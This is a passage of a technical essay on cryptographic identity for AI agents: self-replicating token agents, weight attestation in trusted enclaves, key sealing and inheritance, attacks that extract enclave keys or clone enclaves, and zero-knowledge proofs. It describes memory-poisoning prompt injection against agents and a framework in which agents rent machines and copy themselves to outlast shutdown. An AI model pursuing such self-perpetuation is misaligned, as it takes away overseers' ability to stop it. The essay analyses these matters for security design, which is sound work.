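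An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could reproduce, while one whose token didn't reach it within a set period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself. To make a child, the program copied the parent's settings and changed some at random, such as how often to post or how to word its prompts. These "mutations" did not change the weights. The first agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

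Each child got its own wallet, so its signatures couldn't pass for its parent's. This clearly answers part of the continuity question, because the successor is a new party from the start. The rules covered what happened to a dead agent's money but not its commitments, so they are less help to anyone the parent had made a promise to.

Humans also had more say over the successors than the project's motto, that only AI may create AI, suggests. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes holders of a parent's token voting on the characteristics and purpose of its children. When automated traders began buying up each new agent's tokens within moments of launch, someone, presumably the developers, hurriedly rewrote the launch procedure for the second generation and replaced it again for the third. People can still alter the code that an agent's children will run, even when an enclave stops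 them from altering the running agent.

The public could also influence the running agents, because every mention or reply went into an agent's memory and affected its later posts. Hu and Rong report that attackers exploited this by planting material in that memory, a longer-lasting form of prompt injection.

### Staying alive by copying

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what it would take for an agent to keep itself running without any human sponsor. They require it to work without supervision, obtain its own resources, survive attempts to shut it down and adapt to change. They arrange the route there in four levels:

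- At Level 1, a person pays the bills and can stop the agent by ending the process or cancelling its accounts.
- At Level 2, the agent pays for itself. Its expected revenue E[*R*] is at least its operating cost, which includes the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host or account, so a shutdown can stop it however much money it has.
- At Level 3, the agent rents new machines and starts copies of itself. Its line survives if copies appear faster than others can remove them, or λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).
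- At Level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code as conditions change.

On this scale tee_hee_he would be at Level 1, since its makers supplied the machine and the model account. Spore.fun's agents came closer to Level 2. Qu and colleagues argue that the technical parts for Level 4 already exist and that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term, but they offer little evidence that anyone can make the parts work together. In a 2025 benchmark they cite, agents completed only 2.5% of freelance jobs to a professional standard, though newer models may well do better. They also acknowledge that most existing agents of this kind depend on speculative tokens for income, which makes them vulnerable to a change in one platform's rules.

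Level 3 creates a difficulty for identity because an agent whose keys are copied to another machine would fail the single history test. tee_hee_he had a single history because its secrets existed in one place, which also meant that one person could end it by unplugging a machine. To survive that, an agent needs copies elsewhere, and Qu and colleagues include keys in the state that it would transfer to a new machine.

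Their alternatives don't fully remove the problem. If every copy has its own wallet, the copies are easy to tell apart, but a promise signed by one doesn't obviously bind the rest. If all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, the developer can withdraw the money and leave them without funds. A third arrangement gives each copy a private wallet and sends part of its surplus to a wallet shared with the developer, which settles who gets paid but not who speaks for the group. An agent could keep one key and let only one copy use it at a time, but something outside the copies would then have to decide which one could use it, and whoever ran that service could stop them all from signing.

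## Attesting which weights produced an answer

The tee_hee_he enclave held the account's password but not the language model, so outsiders couldn't tell which model wrote the posts, or whether a model wrote them. Proving which model wrote a post requires running the model in protected hardware that signs a record of the weights, the input and the output.

Two systems attest which weights produced an answer. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to let a model's provider prove facts about the model to regulators and customers without handing over the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes one designed to let people who distrust each other question a model about private data. In one of its examples, a physician searches someone else's database of patient notes.

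### Bringing the GPU inside

Large models run on GPUs, and a server's owner can normally read and alter what is in a GPU's memory. To prevent this, both teams used Intel's TDX to protect a virtual machine with 128 GB of memory and ran an NVIDIA H100 GPU in "confidential computing" mode. In that mode, the GPU produces its own attestation token, which lists its firmware and settings. It also sets up session keys with the virtual machine at start-up, which ties everything that later passes between them to that particular GPU. If the host attached an ordinary GPU instead, a verifier would notice the missing token. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model this way added less than 7% overhead.

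In both threat models, the attacker controls the host, including its disk and all software outside the virtual machine, and can choose which virtual machine to start. Both teams assume that the Intel and NVIDIA chips work as described. They leave it to other defences to stop side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from the protected hardware through things like timing or power use. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical tampering. Duddu and He do close one timing leak from the model itself. Longer answers take longer to write, which could reveal something about the private data, so their model pads every answer to a fixed length. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't extend to other AI chips such as TPUs.

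### One answer through PAL\*M

In PAL\*M, the answer to a single question goes through six steps:

1. The host starts the virtual machine, and the TDX hardware measures its image. The image contains the software that will do the hashing, but not the model.
2. Someone sends a question and a challenge, ideally a fresh random number (a nonce), so that nobody can pass off an old result as new.
3. The virtual machine loads the weights, the tokenizer and the question into protected memory and hashes them there. If the host has altered a file on disk, the hash changes. Once the file is in protected memory, the host can't reach it.
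4. The model runs, and the virtual machine hashes the answer.
5. The virtual machine puts the challenge and the hashes into the report data field, and Intel's hardware and software produce a signed quote.
6. The person who asked passes the quote and the answer to anyone who wants to check them.

For a question *q*, model *M*, tokenizer *T* and answer *r*, the quote covers the hashes *h*(*q*), *h*(*M*), *h*(*T*) and *h*(*r*), along with the GPU's token. It supports the claim that *r* = *M*(*T*(*q*)), meaning this model gave this answer to this question. In a chat, the quote also covers a hash of the conversation so far. The team checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found no way for their assumed attacker to get a false quote accepted.

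Hashing the weights takes most of the time that PAL\*M adds. With Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested (8 billion parameters, 15 GB), one answer took 43.3 seconds with PAL\*M and 14.5 seconds without it on the same protected machine. Hashing accounted for 27 of the extra 29 seconds, and the attestation itself for less than one. The weights needed hashing only once per session, so a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, or about 13% longer. With the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the session took 4% longer.

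### The same question in the Trusted Model Environment

Duddu and He hash the weights once, when the system starts, and reuse the result for every later question. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for their three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The virtual machine also generates a signing key in its own memory, and the hardware attests that key once. Software inside the machine then uses the key to sign everything afterwards, so they don't need to request a new hardware quote for every answer.

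Three signatures then build on one another:

- *σ*(model) covers the hash of the weights.
- *σ*(in) covers the hash of a private input, such as a document.
- *σ*(answer) covers *h*(*π*, *σ*(in), *σ*(model), *y*), where *π* is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and *y* is the answer.

The third signature covers the first two, so nobody can swap the model or the document without invalidating that signature. In the tests with private documents, signing with the software key added at most 0.005% to the running time, not counting the hashing at start-up. A hardware quote added at most 0.13%.

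An enclave stops the host from reading a document, but the model inside can still repeat it to whoever asks. Under adversarial prompts, the unmodified Ministral-8B and gemma-2-9b gave away sensitive details in every test. Duddu and He therefore train a small set of extra weights to make the model more discreet, and have a second model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite it if it leaks. Together these cut word-for-word leaks to about 1%. Qwen3-8B takes 8.6 seconds to check an answer and another 29.4 to rewrite it, while Ministral-8B needs only about two seconds to answer. The leaks are also a good reason to keep a signing key out of a model's context even inside an enclave, since a cleverly worded question might get the model to print it.

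When Qwen3-8B rewrites an answer, the user receives Qwen's wording. The system signs separate records for the check and the rewrite, so a verifier can see that two models were involved. *KNOX* (2026) does much the same for agents that use one model to plan, another to act and a third to judge. Its records tie each model's output to a hash of that model's weights so that nobody can swap a model undetected.

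Both main systems pass the model binding test if the hardware is sound. A developer who secretly replaced model A with the cheaper model C would produce records with the wrong weight hash.

### What a verifier must already know

A weight hash is meaningless without something to compare it with. The verifier first needs the chip makers' public keys and the measurement of a virtual machine whose software they trust. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the hash is believable only because the server's code computed it, and the verifier can read that code if it is open source. A dishonest server could load one set of weights and report the hash of another, but its software would then have a different measurement.

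The verifier also has to know which model the hash belongs to. Anyone can download an open model and hash it. With a closed model, the developer has to publish the hash, and outsiders can confirm only that the same secret weights answered each time. *Attestable Audit* offers a way to learn more. An enclave loads the secret weights, runs a benchmark (such as a test of resistance to prompt injection), and issues a certificate that links the score to the hash. A customer who later sees that hash knows the answer came from the model that got the score.

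System prompts have the same problem. If the operator publishes only a hash of its prompt, customers can confirm that the prompt hasn't changed since, but it could have contained "never mention faults" from the beginning.

Someone also has to maintain the list of approved hashes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency would sign a manifest listing the hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt and software, and enter it in a public log when it adopts the policy. This stops the agency from changing the rules retroactively. But Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also maintains the manifest, and would prefer that an independent body do it.

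### Tying a key to the weights

Neither system gives the model a lasting key. The hardware signs PAL\*M's quotes, while Duddu and He's system keeps its signing key in memory, and their paper doesn't describe any way to save it. To give model A an identity that survives a restart, the operator would have to store A's key on disk in a form the operator can't read.

The standard method is sealing, in which an enclave encrypts the data with a key that the processor derives from a secret built into the chip and from the identity of the running program. The encrypted file can then be stored on an ordinary disk. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey, describes two options in SGX, an Intel technology that protects single programs. The sealing key can depend on the exact code, so that the program can no longer decrypt the file if it is changed in any way. Alternatively, the key can depend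 on who signed the code, so that other programs from the same publisher can decrypt the file too.

Neither option automatically involves the weights. In PAL\*M, the hardware measures the virtual machine before the model is loaded, so a key sealed to that measurement would be available to the same software running A, B or C. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) describes a similar weakness. Its enclaves use a list of authorised programs that isn't part of the code hash, so a host could restart the same enclave with a malicious list and try to unseal data saved under the original.

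There are two ways to fix this for a model. The hardware can measure the weights at launch along with the code, as in Bicakci's design. Alternatively, the code can hash the weights and use the key only if the hash matches a value written into the program.

Sealing doesn't ensure that A has a single history. Identical enclaves on one machine derive identical sealing keys, so an operator could start two instances of A, let both unseal A's signing key, and give them different test logs for B. The instances would then produce conflicting statements, each with a genuine attestation. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) suggests a partial remedy for small devices, in which trusted software on the device limits how many enclaves with the same measurement can run at once. A limit of one would prevent two copies of A from running simultaneously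 on that device, but the operator could still run A twice in succession with different logs.

### Who inherits the key?

Suppose only A's exact weights can unlock A's key, and the developer fine-tunes A into B. B's weights have a different hash, so B can't use the key unless someone has provided for the change.

The strictest policy is not to support updates at all. *MAGE* (2020), a method for enclaves to verify one another, deliberately takes this approach because changed code may behave differently and people should inspect it again. Under this policy, B would get a new key and have to earn trust from scratch, and it couldn't use A's key to retract A's promise.

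SGX's publisher option is the most permissive. If the developer signs the software for B, B can open A's sealed key. But the developer could also sign a short program that prints the key, so A's exclusive control would depend entirely on the developer not doing so.

Other designs require someone's consent. In *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018), the first version of an enclave's code lets a program with a different measurement receive the secret if enough people approve, including senior managers as well as the usual administrator. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018) lets each user of a key-storage service name the new version they trust, and the old enclave checks the new one's attestation before it hands over that user's keys. This is meant to stop a malicious or coerced operator from "upgrading" to software that doesn't protect the keys. A similar rule could give the auditor who holds A's promise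 a say in whether B inherits A's key.

*Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) covers the easier case of moving an unchanged program to another machine. The receiving enclave must have the same measurement, and the program's provider can add its own policies. An unchanged A could therefore keep its identity when moved between two machines of the same cloud provider.

Whoever writes the migration policy decides which successor counts as the same party, and the hardware only enforces that decision. The hardware can't distinguish a minor correction from retraining that reverses everything A was known for, because it measures only the hash, which changes in both cases.

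PAL\*M can also attest a fine-tuning run, which could give a policy better evidence. The record includes hashes of the original weights, the new weights, the training settings and the dataset. Users would have a hardware report that the training happened, whereas with CoSAI's family trees of signed models they have to rely on a firm's claim.

Attesting the dataset takes some care, because it often stays on the host's disk, where an attacker could alter it during training, and the software reads its records in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record *d* together with its position at the moment of reading, and multiplies the results:

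*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

The multiplication takes place in a finite field, so the result stays a fixed size, and it doesn't depend on the reading order. The position numbers reveal when a host supplies a different record from the one the software requested. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples took 262 minutes with this method and 258 minutes without it.

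An enclave could in principle release A's key only to models with an attested record of fine-tuning from A on approved data. None of the designs above does this, and it would only partly solve the problem, because a direct descendant of A can still behave very differently from A. Sealing with a migration policy does better on the continuity test than an ordinary key, because the rule for which models inherit the key can be fixed and published in advance, though the developer will usually write that rule.

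### A proposal to sign every output

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) takes a more conventional approach, in which the model's provider holds all the keys. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The label "Standards Track" on its first page gives only its intended status, and the draft is not itself a standard. Its only author works at CyberSecAI, a London company. The draft appeared on 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October under the IETF's six-month limit.

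Sharif proposes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantised version, each deployment and each output. There are three levels of keys:

- A root key lasts for years and stays in a secure hardware module.
- A model signing key lasts for months. Each model family has one, which signs the records for weights and deployments.
- An inference key lasts for days or weeks. Each deployed instance has its own, which signs the outputs.

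The deployment record binds the public inference key to a weight hash and can include a hardware attestation. Each answer then comes with a signature over the answer's hash, the weight hash, the time, a nonce, a sequence number and, optionally, a hash of the question.

A signed receipt of this kind would give customers a convenient way to prove later what a provider's system had told them, but it is much weaker evidence of which model produced the answer. Sharif lists "silent substitution", in which a provider secretly switches to a cheaper model, among the threats, but the provider's own software fills in the weight hash and signs it. *FlashProve-Next* objects to such receipts because each is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The hardware attestation could provide the missing evidence if it covered both the inference key and the software that hashes the weights.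 However, the draft's steps for a full verification do not include checking the attestation, and for an ordinary answer even comparing the weight hash with known models is optional.

Two deployments of A would have different inference keys, so an auditor with statements from both could tell them apart. If the developer replaced A with B, B would get new inference keys, but the same model signing key could be used to certify both if the developer placed them in the same "family", a choice the draft leaves to the provider.

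Another Internet-Draft by Tsyrulnikov describes signed receipts that rely on an enclave's attestation. It doesn't cover GPU attestation, which limits its use for large models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor selling certificates that bind each output to its input, weights and enclave. The closest it found were the signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to their models' intermediate reasoning.

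### A true record of a doctored input

Even perfect attestation shows only that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output. If the developer gives A doctored test logs for B and A clears B as a result, the record will be accurate but will still mislead the auditor.

A cruder trick is to ask A to repeat the sentence "I found no faults in B". Sharif's draft acknowledges that anyone with access to a model can get signed outputs for inputs of their choice. Including a hash of the question helps only if the recipient has the question and checks the hash against it. An auditor should therefore insist on seeing the whole input, including the system prompt, and treat a signed answer without it as nearly worthless.

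In Bicakci's grant system, the agency records a hash of each proposal as it arrives, before any software cleans up the file, and the final signed record includes that hash. An applicant who suspects that the model saw a shortened version can compare the recorded hash with a hash of their own copy. The auditor can't make this comparison for B's logs, because they have no copy from before the developer edited them. Bicakci also stresses that even with an unaltered input, attestation doesn't certify that the model made a good decision.

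These systems therefore pass only half of the exclusive control test. The operator can't copy the key out of a sound enclave, but it can still get almost any sentence signed by choosing what the model reads.

An operator could rerun the model and keep the answer it prefers. To limit this, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire after a set time. If a nonce lasted five minutes, one machine could still complete six of the 43-second runs from their tests, and ten machines could complete sixty. They also suggest that verifiers accept only records of whole sessions, which would reveal earlier attempts in the same conversation. An operator could get around that by starting a new conversation for each attempt.

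## When attestation keys leak or an enclave is cloned

An attested record of a model's output is reliable only if the key that signs it is secure. Chantasantitam and colleagues excluded physical tampering from their threat model, but in autumn 2025 researchers showed that such tampering can cost under $1,000, and in one case under €50. Even if the chips haven't been tampered with, an operator can run two copies of an enclave under one key or restore an enclave to an earlier state.

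### Watching the memory bus

Most of an enclave's data sits in memory modules outside the processor, which encrypts the data before sending it there. The 2025 attacks WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that current server chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An eavesdropper can't read the data but can see when a value recurs. Signing software fetches different stored values depending on the bits of its secret key, so the pattern of repeats can reveal the key. Intel's older SGX for desktop computers varied the ciphertext on every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped this to protect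 up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, which is far too little for a large model's weights.

Battering RAM also interferes with the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) describes a board that behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

| Attack | Affected systems | Equipment | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing SGX attestations, in under 45 minutes |
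| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which on Intel can include attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys; on AMD, keys held by software in a protected virtual machine |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, one of the universities that developed the attack. The WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

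### Vouching for a model that never ran

Every Intel server that supports enclaves has a provisioning key. Intel certifies this key, which is used to certify the attestation key that signs the machine's quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning key from a machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any quote without an enclave.

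Suppose the developer of model A extracts the attestation key from a server it owns. An employee types "I found no faults in B", hashes the sentence, and puts that hash in a forged quote beside the hash of A's weights and the measurement of the approved software. The auditor's checks all pass, although A never ran. A GPU attestation token wouldn't expose the fraud either. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a token from a different computer while they ran a language-model front end without protection. In PAL\*M, software in the virtual machine ties the GPU to that machine, but a forged quote can describe a virtual machine that doesn't exist.

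The attacker doesn't need physical access to the server that runs A, because a standard verifier accepts quotes from any genuine Intel chip. The attacker can therefore use one compromised machine to impersonate an enclave anywhere in the world.

An auditor who already has A's public key is somewhat safer, because a forged quote can only introduce a new key. But an attacker can also use the interposer to try to extract A's existing private key. Without forging an attestation, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to get the master key that all the network's nodes share. A's signing key would be exposed in the same way whenever the enclave unsealed it to sign something.

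### What a patch can't reach

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to withstand these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so the weakness will remain for the life of the hardware.

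The vendors consistently exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but customers may not know this. Wombatech (2025) quotes Anthropic describing an enclave that "includes protections against physical attacks", and notes that Microsoft's marketing discusses enclaves without mentioning the exclusion.

Intel can revoke a key once it knows about a leak. TEE.fail used a bot to issue fake attestations under a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. A verifier using an old saved list would still accept the fakes. Revocation also does little against a developer who secretly extracts a key from its own server.

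In 2026 a software attack reached even deeper into one generation of AMD chips. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the secret seed from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed these keys so that outdated firmware couldn't pass itself off as current. The chip starts with the root seed *T*₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

*T*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*T*ᵢ)

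Firmware with security version *i* receives a key derived from *T*ᵢ. Since nobody can run a hash backwards, someone who breaks version 3 can work out the values for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4. Anyone who has the root seed can compute every value in the chain. Shen and Qin got their own code running on old firmware and recovered the seed because AMD hadn't properly protected the chip's fuses against writing. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, so updating the firmware doesn't help a chip whose seed has already leaked.

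This attack needs administrator control of the host and its firmware, but no interposer, so it falls within the threat model that enclaves are supposed to handle. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, and a verifier could reasonably refuse attestations from those chips.

### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, want attestations to include a "proof of cloud", meaning cryptographic evidence that the machine belongs to a known data-centre operator.

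In Sakurai's version, a company records the unique ID of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for that processor. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares its chip ID with the one in the company's certificate. A key stolen from a server the company doesn't own fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's ID. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which Sakurai reports now ships with Intel's attestation software.

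According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Amazon and Microsoft sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but Google did not do so for its ordinary TDX machines. The writer could run Google's published firmware in a "basement lab" and produce an attestation that looked like it came from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix. The survey also found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so.

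A location certificate shows only where a machine was when the certificate was issued. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data centre could move a certified machine out of the building, and the machine would go on producing valid proofs until the certificate expired or someone revoked it. The certificate also has to come from a party the verifier trusts. If A's developer owns the data centre, the auditor learns from its certificate only that the company under investigation has the machine.

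### Two promises from one saved state

Now suppose that the chip is sound and the building is well guarded. A keeps a list of its promises in sealed storage and checks the list before it signs a new one. Its saved state *S*₀ contains no promises. The operator has two requests for it:

- *I*₁ comes from the auditor, who wants a promise to report every fault in B.
- *I*₂ comes from a firm that is selling B and wants a promise never to disclose B's faults.

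A single enclave takes the requests in order. On the first request, *I*₁, it signs a promise and saves the new state *S*₁ = *F*(*S*₀, *I*₁), where *F* is the program's computation on its state and an input. When the second request, *I*₂, arrives, the enclave finds the earlier promise on its list and refuses.

The operator instead starts two enclaves and gives both *S*₀. One receives *I*₁ and ends in state *F*(*S*₀, *I*₁), and the other receives *I*₂ and ends in *F*(*S*₀, *I*₂). Each finds an empty list and signs. Both signatures verify under A's key, both attestations are genuine, and both copies followed their rule. The auditor and the seller each hold a promise that A would have refused to make if it had known about the other promise.

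An operator with only one enclave can get the same result by rollback. The operator lets A sign for the auditor, shuts the enclave down, restores the old file containing *S*₀ and restarts the enclave, which leaves A with no record of the auditor.

*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) examines both attacks on Intel's SGX. Identical enclaves on one machine share a sealing key, and Intel acknowledges that it offers no way to tell the enclaves apart.

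The researchers examined 72 SGX applications from two published lists, reading the source code where they could get it and the design papers otherwise. They counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could gain something from the attack beyond stopping the service. Fourteen were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against cloning or rollback, and the other three were protected only against rollback.

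In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) report that nine of the 14 vulnerable applications were databases or key-value stores, in which an operator could show different customers different versions of the same data. None of the seven machine-learning systems was vulnerable, but an AI agent that keeps a record of its promises has more in common with the databases. The findings don't cover 55 of the 148 projects in the categories considered, because those projects lacked proper design documents.

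### Counters and clone detectors

The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new number with the state. If the operator restores an old file, its number is lower than the counter, and the enclave does not load it.

Clones can defeat a counter if the program uses it carelessly. Briongos and Soriente showed this on BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, after adding a counter that other researchers had proposed as a fix. Suppose the counter is at 7. One copy raises it to 8, and the operator pauses that copy while the other raises it to 9. Both then read 9 from the counter and save different data under that number. The system later accepts either version as the genuine entry 9.

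Anyone who relies on a hardware counter has to trust both the hardware's maker and the programmer who decided when to read the counter. Briongos and colleagues report that hardware counters aren't available for SGX in the cloud, so most cloud customers can't use them. Another system in the study, Proof of Luck, avoids clones by reserving every counter on the machine when it starts. This prevents a second copy from running, but it also blocks any other program that needs a counter.

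Briongos and Soriente's defence, CloneBuster, lets an enclave check for clones of itself on the same processor. Programs on a processor share a small, fast memory called a cache. Each enclave repeatedly fills a part of the cache determined by its program and times how long it takes to read its data back. A clone runs the same program, so it fills the same part of the cache, which pushes out the first enclave's data and slows its reads. The enclave can then stop and notify its owner. In tests, CloneBuster achieved an F1 score, which combines missed clones and false alarms, of up to 0.999 out of 1, and it slowed the program by at most 4%.

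CloneBuster needs no outside party, but it detects only clones that run at the same time on the same machine. It also needs a counter to prevent rollback. A malicious operator can trigger false alarms by filling the cache, although an operator who wants to stop A can already do so by switching it off.

### Witnesses and public ledgers

Other designs keep a record of A's latest state outside the machine. Before A signs, its enclave sends the hash of A's new state to a group of witnesses. A signs only if enough of them confirm that the new state follows from the last one they approved.

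If at most one of four witnesses is dishonest, three approvals are enough. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so at least one honest witness would have to approve both of A's conflicting states, and it will refuse the second. In general, 3*f* + 1 witnesses can tolerate *f* dishonest ones if each new state needs 2*f* + 1 approvals.

ROTE, one such design, uses enclaves on different machines as the witnesses. An operator who cloned the whole group during setup could fork everything that depended on it, so ROTE relies on a trusted administrator at that stage. NARRATOR, a later design, replaces the administrator with a blockchain. The witnesses also need different operators, because four enclaves in the developer's own building offer little protection if the developer can extract their keys with an interposer.

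A public ledger serves the same purpose with a larger, more open group of witnesses. A publishes the hash of each new state, the ledger orders the entries, and the auditor accepts a promise only if it matches A's entry. Of the 11 applications that Briongos and Soriente found using a trusted outside party, nine relied on a ledger, and at least one working AI agent does too. Users must trust that no coalition can rewrite the ledger, and A's enclave needs a reliable way to check that the operator is showing it the real ledger. Publishing takes time and usually costs money. If the operator cuts A off from the ledger or the witnesses, A can't sign at all, but that is far better than signing twice.

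### Signatures that give away the key

Another approach lets the copies sign but punishes the party if their signed statements contradict each other. Cryptographers call such schemes double-authentication-preventing signatures, although they only deter such contradictions. A simple version builds on the Schnorr signature, a common type of digital signature.

A numbers its statements. For each number it chooses a secret random value *k* and publishes in advance a value *R* that fixes *k* without revealing it. To sign message *m* with signing key *x*, it computes

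*e* = hash(*R*, *m*) and *s* = *k* + *e* · *x* (mod *q*)

where *q* is a large prime number and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*. A verifier checks the signature and also checks that *R* is the one published for that number.

If two copies start from the same saved state, both will use the next number, say 5, and therefore the same *k*. Their messages differ, so they produce *s*₁ = *k* + *e*₁*x* and *s*₂ = *k* + *e*₂*x*. Anyone who has both can subtract one from the other to remove *k*, and then solve for the key:

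*x* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂) (mod *q*)

With toy numbers, let *q* = 101, *x* = 23 and *k* = 40. If the two hashes are 5 and 9, the signatures are 54 and 45. Then *x* = 9 / (−4), which is 23 modulo 101.

This scheme needs no counter or witnesses when A signs, but someone has to see both signatures. If the auditor and the seller never compare signatures, the conflict goes undetected. The scheme also detects a conflict only when both statements have the same number. A can safely sign a promise numbered 5 and a contradictory one numbered 6, so each statement should include a hash of the previous one to let a reader ask for the full history.

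Whether the penalty deters anyone depends on who suffers from it. On a blockchain, the key may control a deposit that the operator would lose. If A's key protects nothing the developer values, the developer may even welcome the leak. It could start two copies on purpose, collect two signatures with the same number, and publish both. From then on anyone could sign as A, and the developer could dismiss A's awkward promise to the auditor as a forgery. The auditor would need a dated entry in a public log to show that the promise came before the leak. An honest operator could also destroy A's identity by accident, simply by restoring a backup after a crash. (A quantum key that the laws of physics prevented anyone from copying would avoid the need for a penalty.)

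### When the operator has the machine

An operator with physical custody is the hardest adversary for an AI party because it can combine all of these attacks and take as long as it likes. It can extract the key, restore an old state, and choose which messages get in and out. A person who suspects that someone has copied their signing key can call the bank from another phone, but A has no channel outside the operator's control. If A noticed something wrong and tried to warn the auditor, the operator could block the warning and restart A from a state saved before it noticed.

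Cloud custody helps when the untrusted party is the cloud's customer. A developer who rents a machine from a large provider can't walk in and attach an interposer, and the provider would risk its reputation by helping. The developer can still start two copies of A and feed them different inputs, so the auditor also needs witnesses or a ledger. Cloud custody is also weak protection against governments. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, a court or security agency could compel a provider to cooperate in secret.

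*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that when several operators run the same computation, a single honest one can expose a false result, but if they all hold the same secret, any of them can leak it. Copying A's key to three clouds would therefore make it easier to steal. A safer method is to split the key into three shares, any two of which can produce a signature without assembling the whole key. This is slower because the machines have to exchange messages for each signature.

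Different parties have to hold the shares. Buying chips from different makers wouldn't be enough on its own, since TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD. If the developer held one of A's three shares and two independent companies held the others, the developer couldn't sign as A by breaking into its own machine. The two companies should also each keep A's list of promises, so that they can refuse to help sign a new promise that contradicts it.

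## An agent whose weights are computed from its key

An enclave ties a key to a model only as long as the chip's secrets stay protected. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent that ties them together mathematically instead. A program computes the weights of the agent's small neural network from its signing key, so the key determines the weights. The agent ran on a public test version of the Solana blockchain, where the coins have no monetary value. Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone check from the public record that each step used those weights, without seeing the weights or the key.

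### Proving something about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a developer might want to prove that its model's weights match a published hash and produce a particular answer to a particular question. Giving the verifier the weights would prove this, but the verifier would then have the model.

Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual arrangement. The two sides first write the computation as a fixed set of arithmetic constraints, called a circuit *C*. The public values *x* are the question and the answer. The private values *w* are the weights and some of the numbers that the model computes along the way. The prover then shows that it knows a *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = 1, meaning that every constraint holds. A proof system of this kind needs three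 properties:

- Completeness means that an honest prover's proof always passes.
- Soundness means that a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about *w* except that the statement is true.

To make a short proof, the prover encodes its private values as polynomials and commits to them. The verifier asks for the polynomials' values at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier will almost certainly catch a prover who has changed a private value. Random masks hide the private values from the verifier.

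The prover can do this without the verifier present. It can get its random points by hashing everything it has sent so far, which stops it from choosing convenient ones. The result is a single file that anyone can check later, as with a signature.

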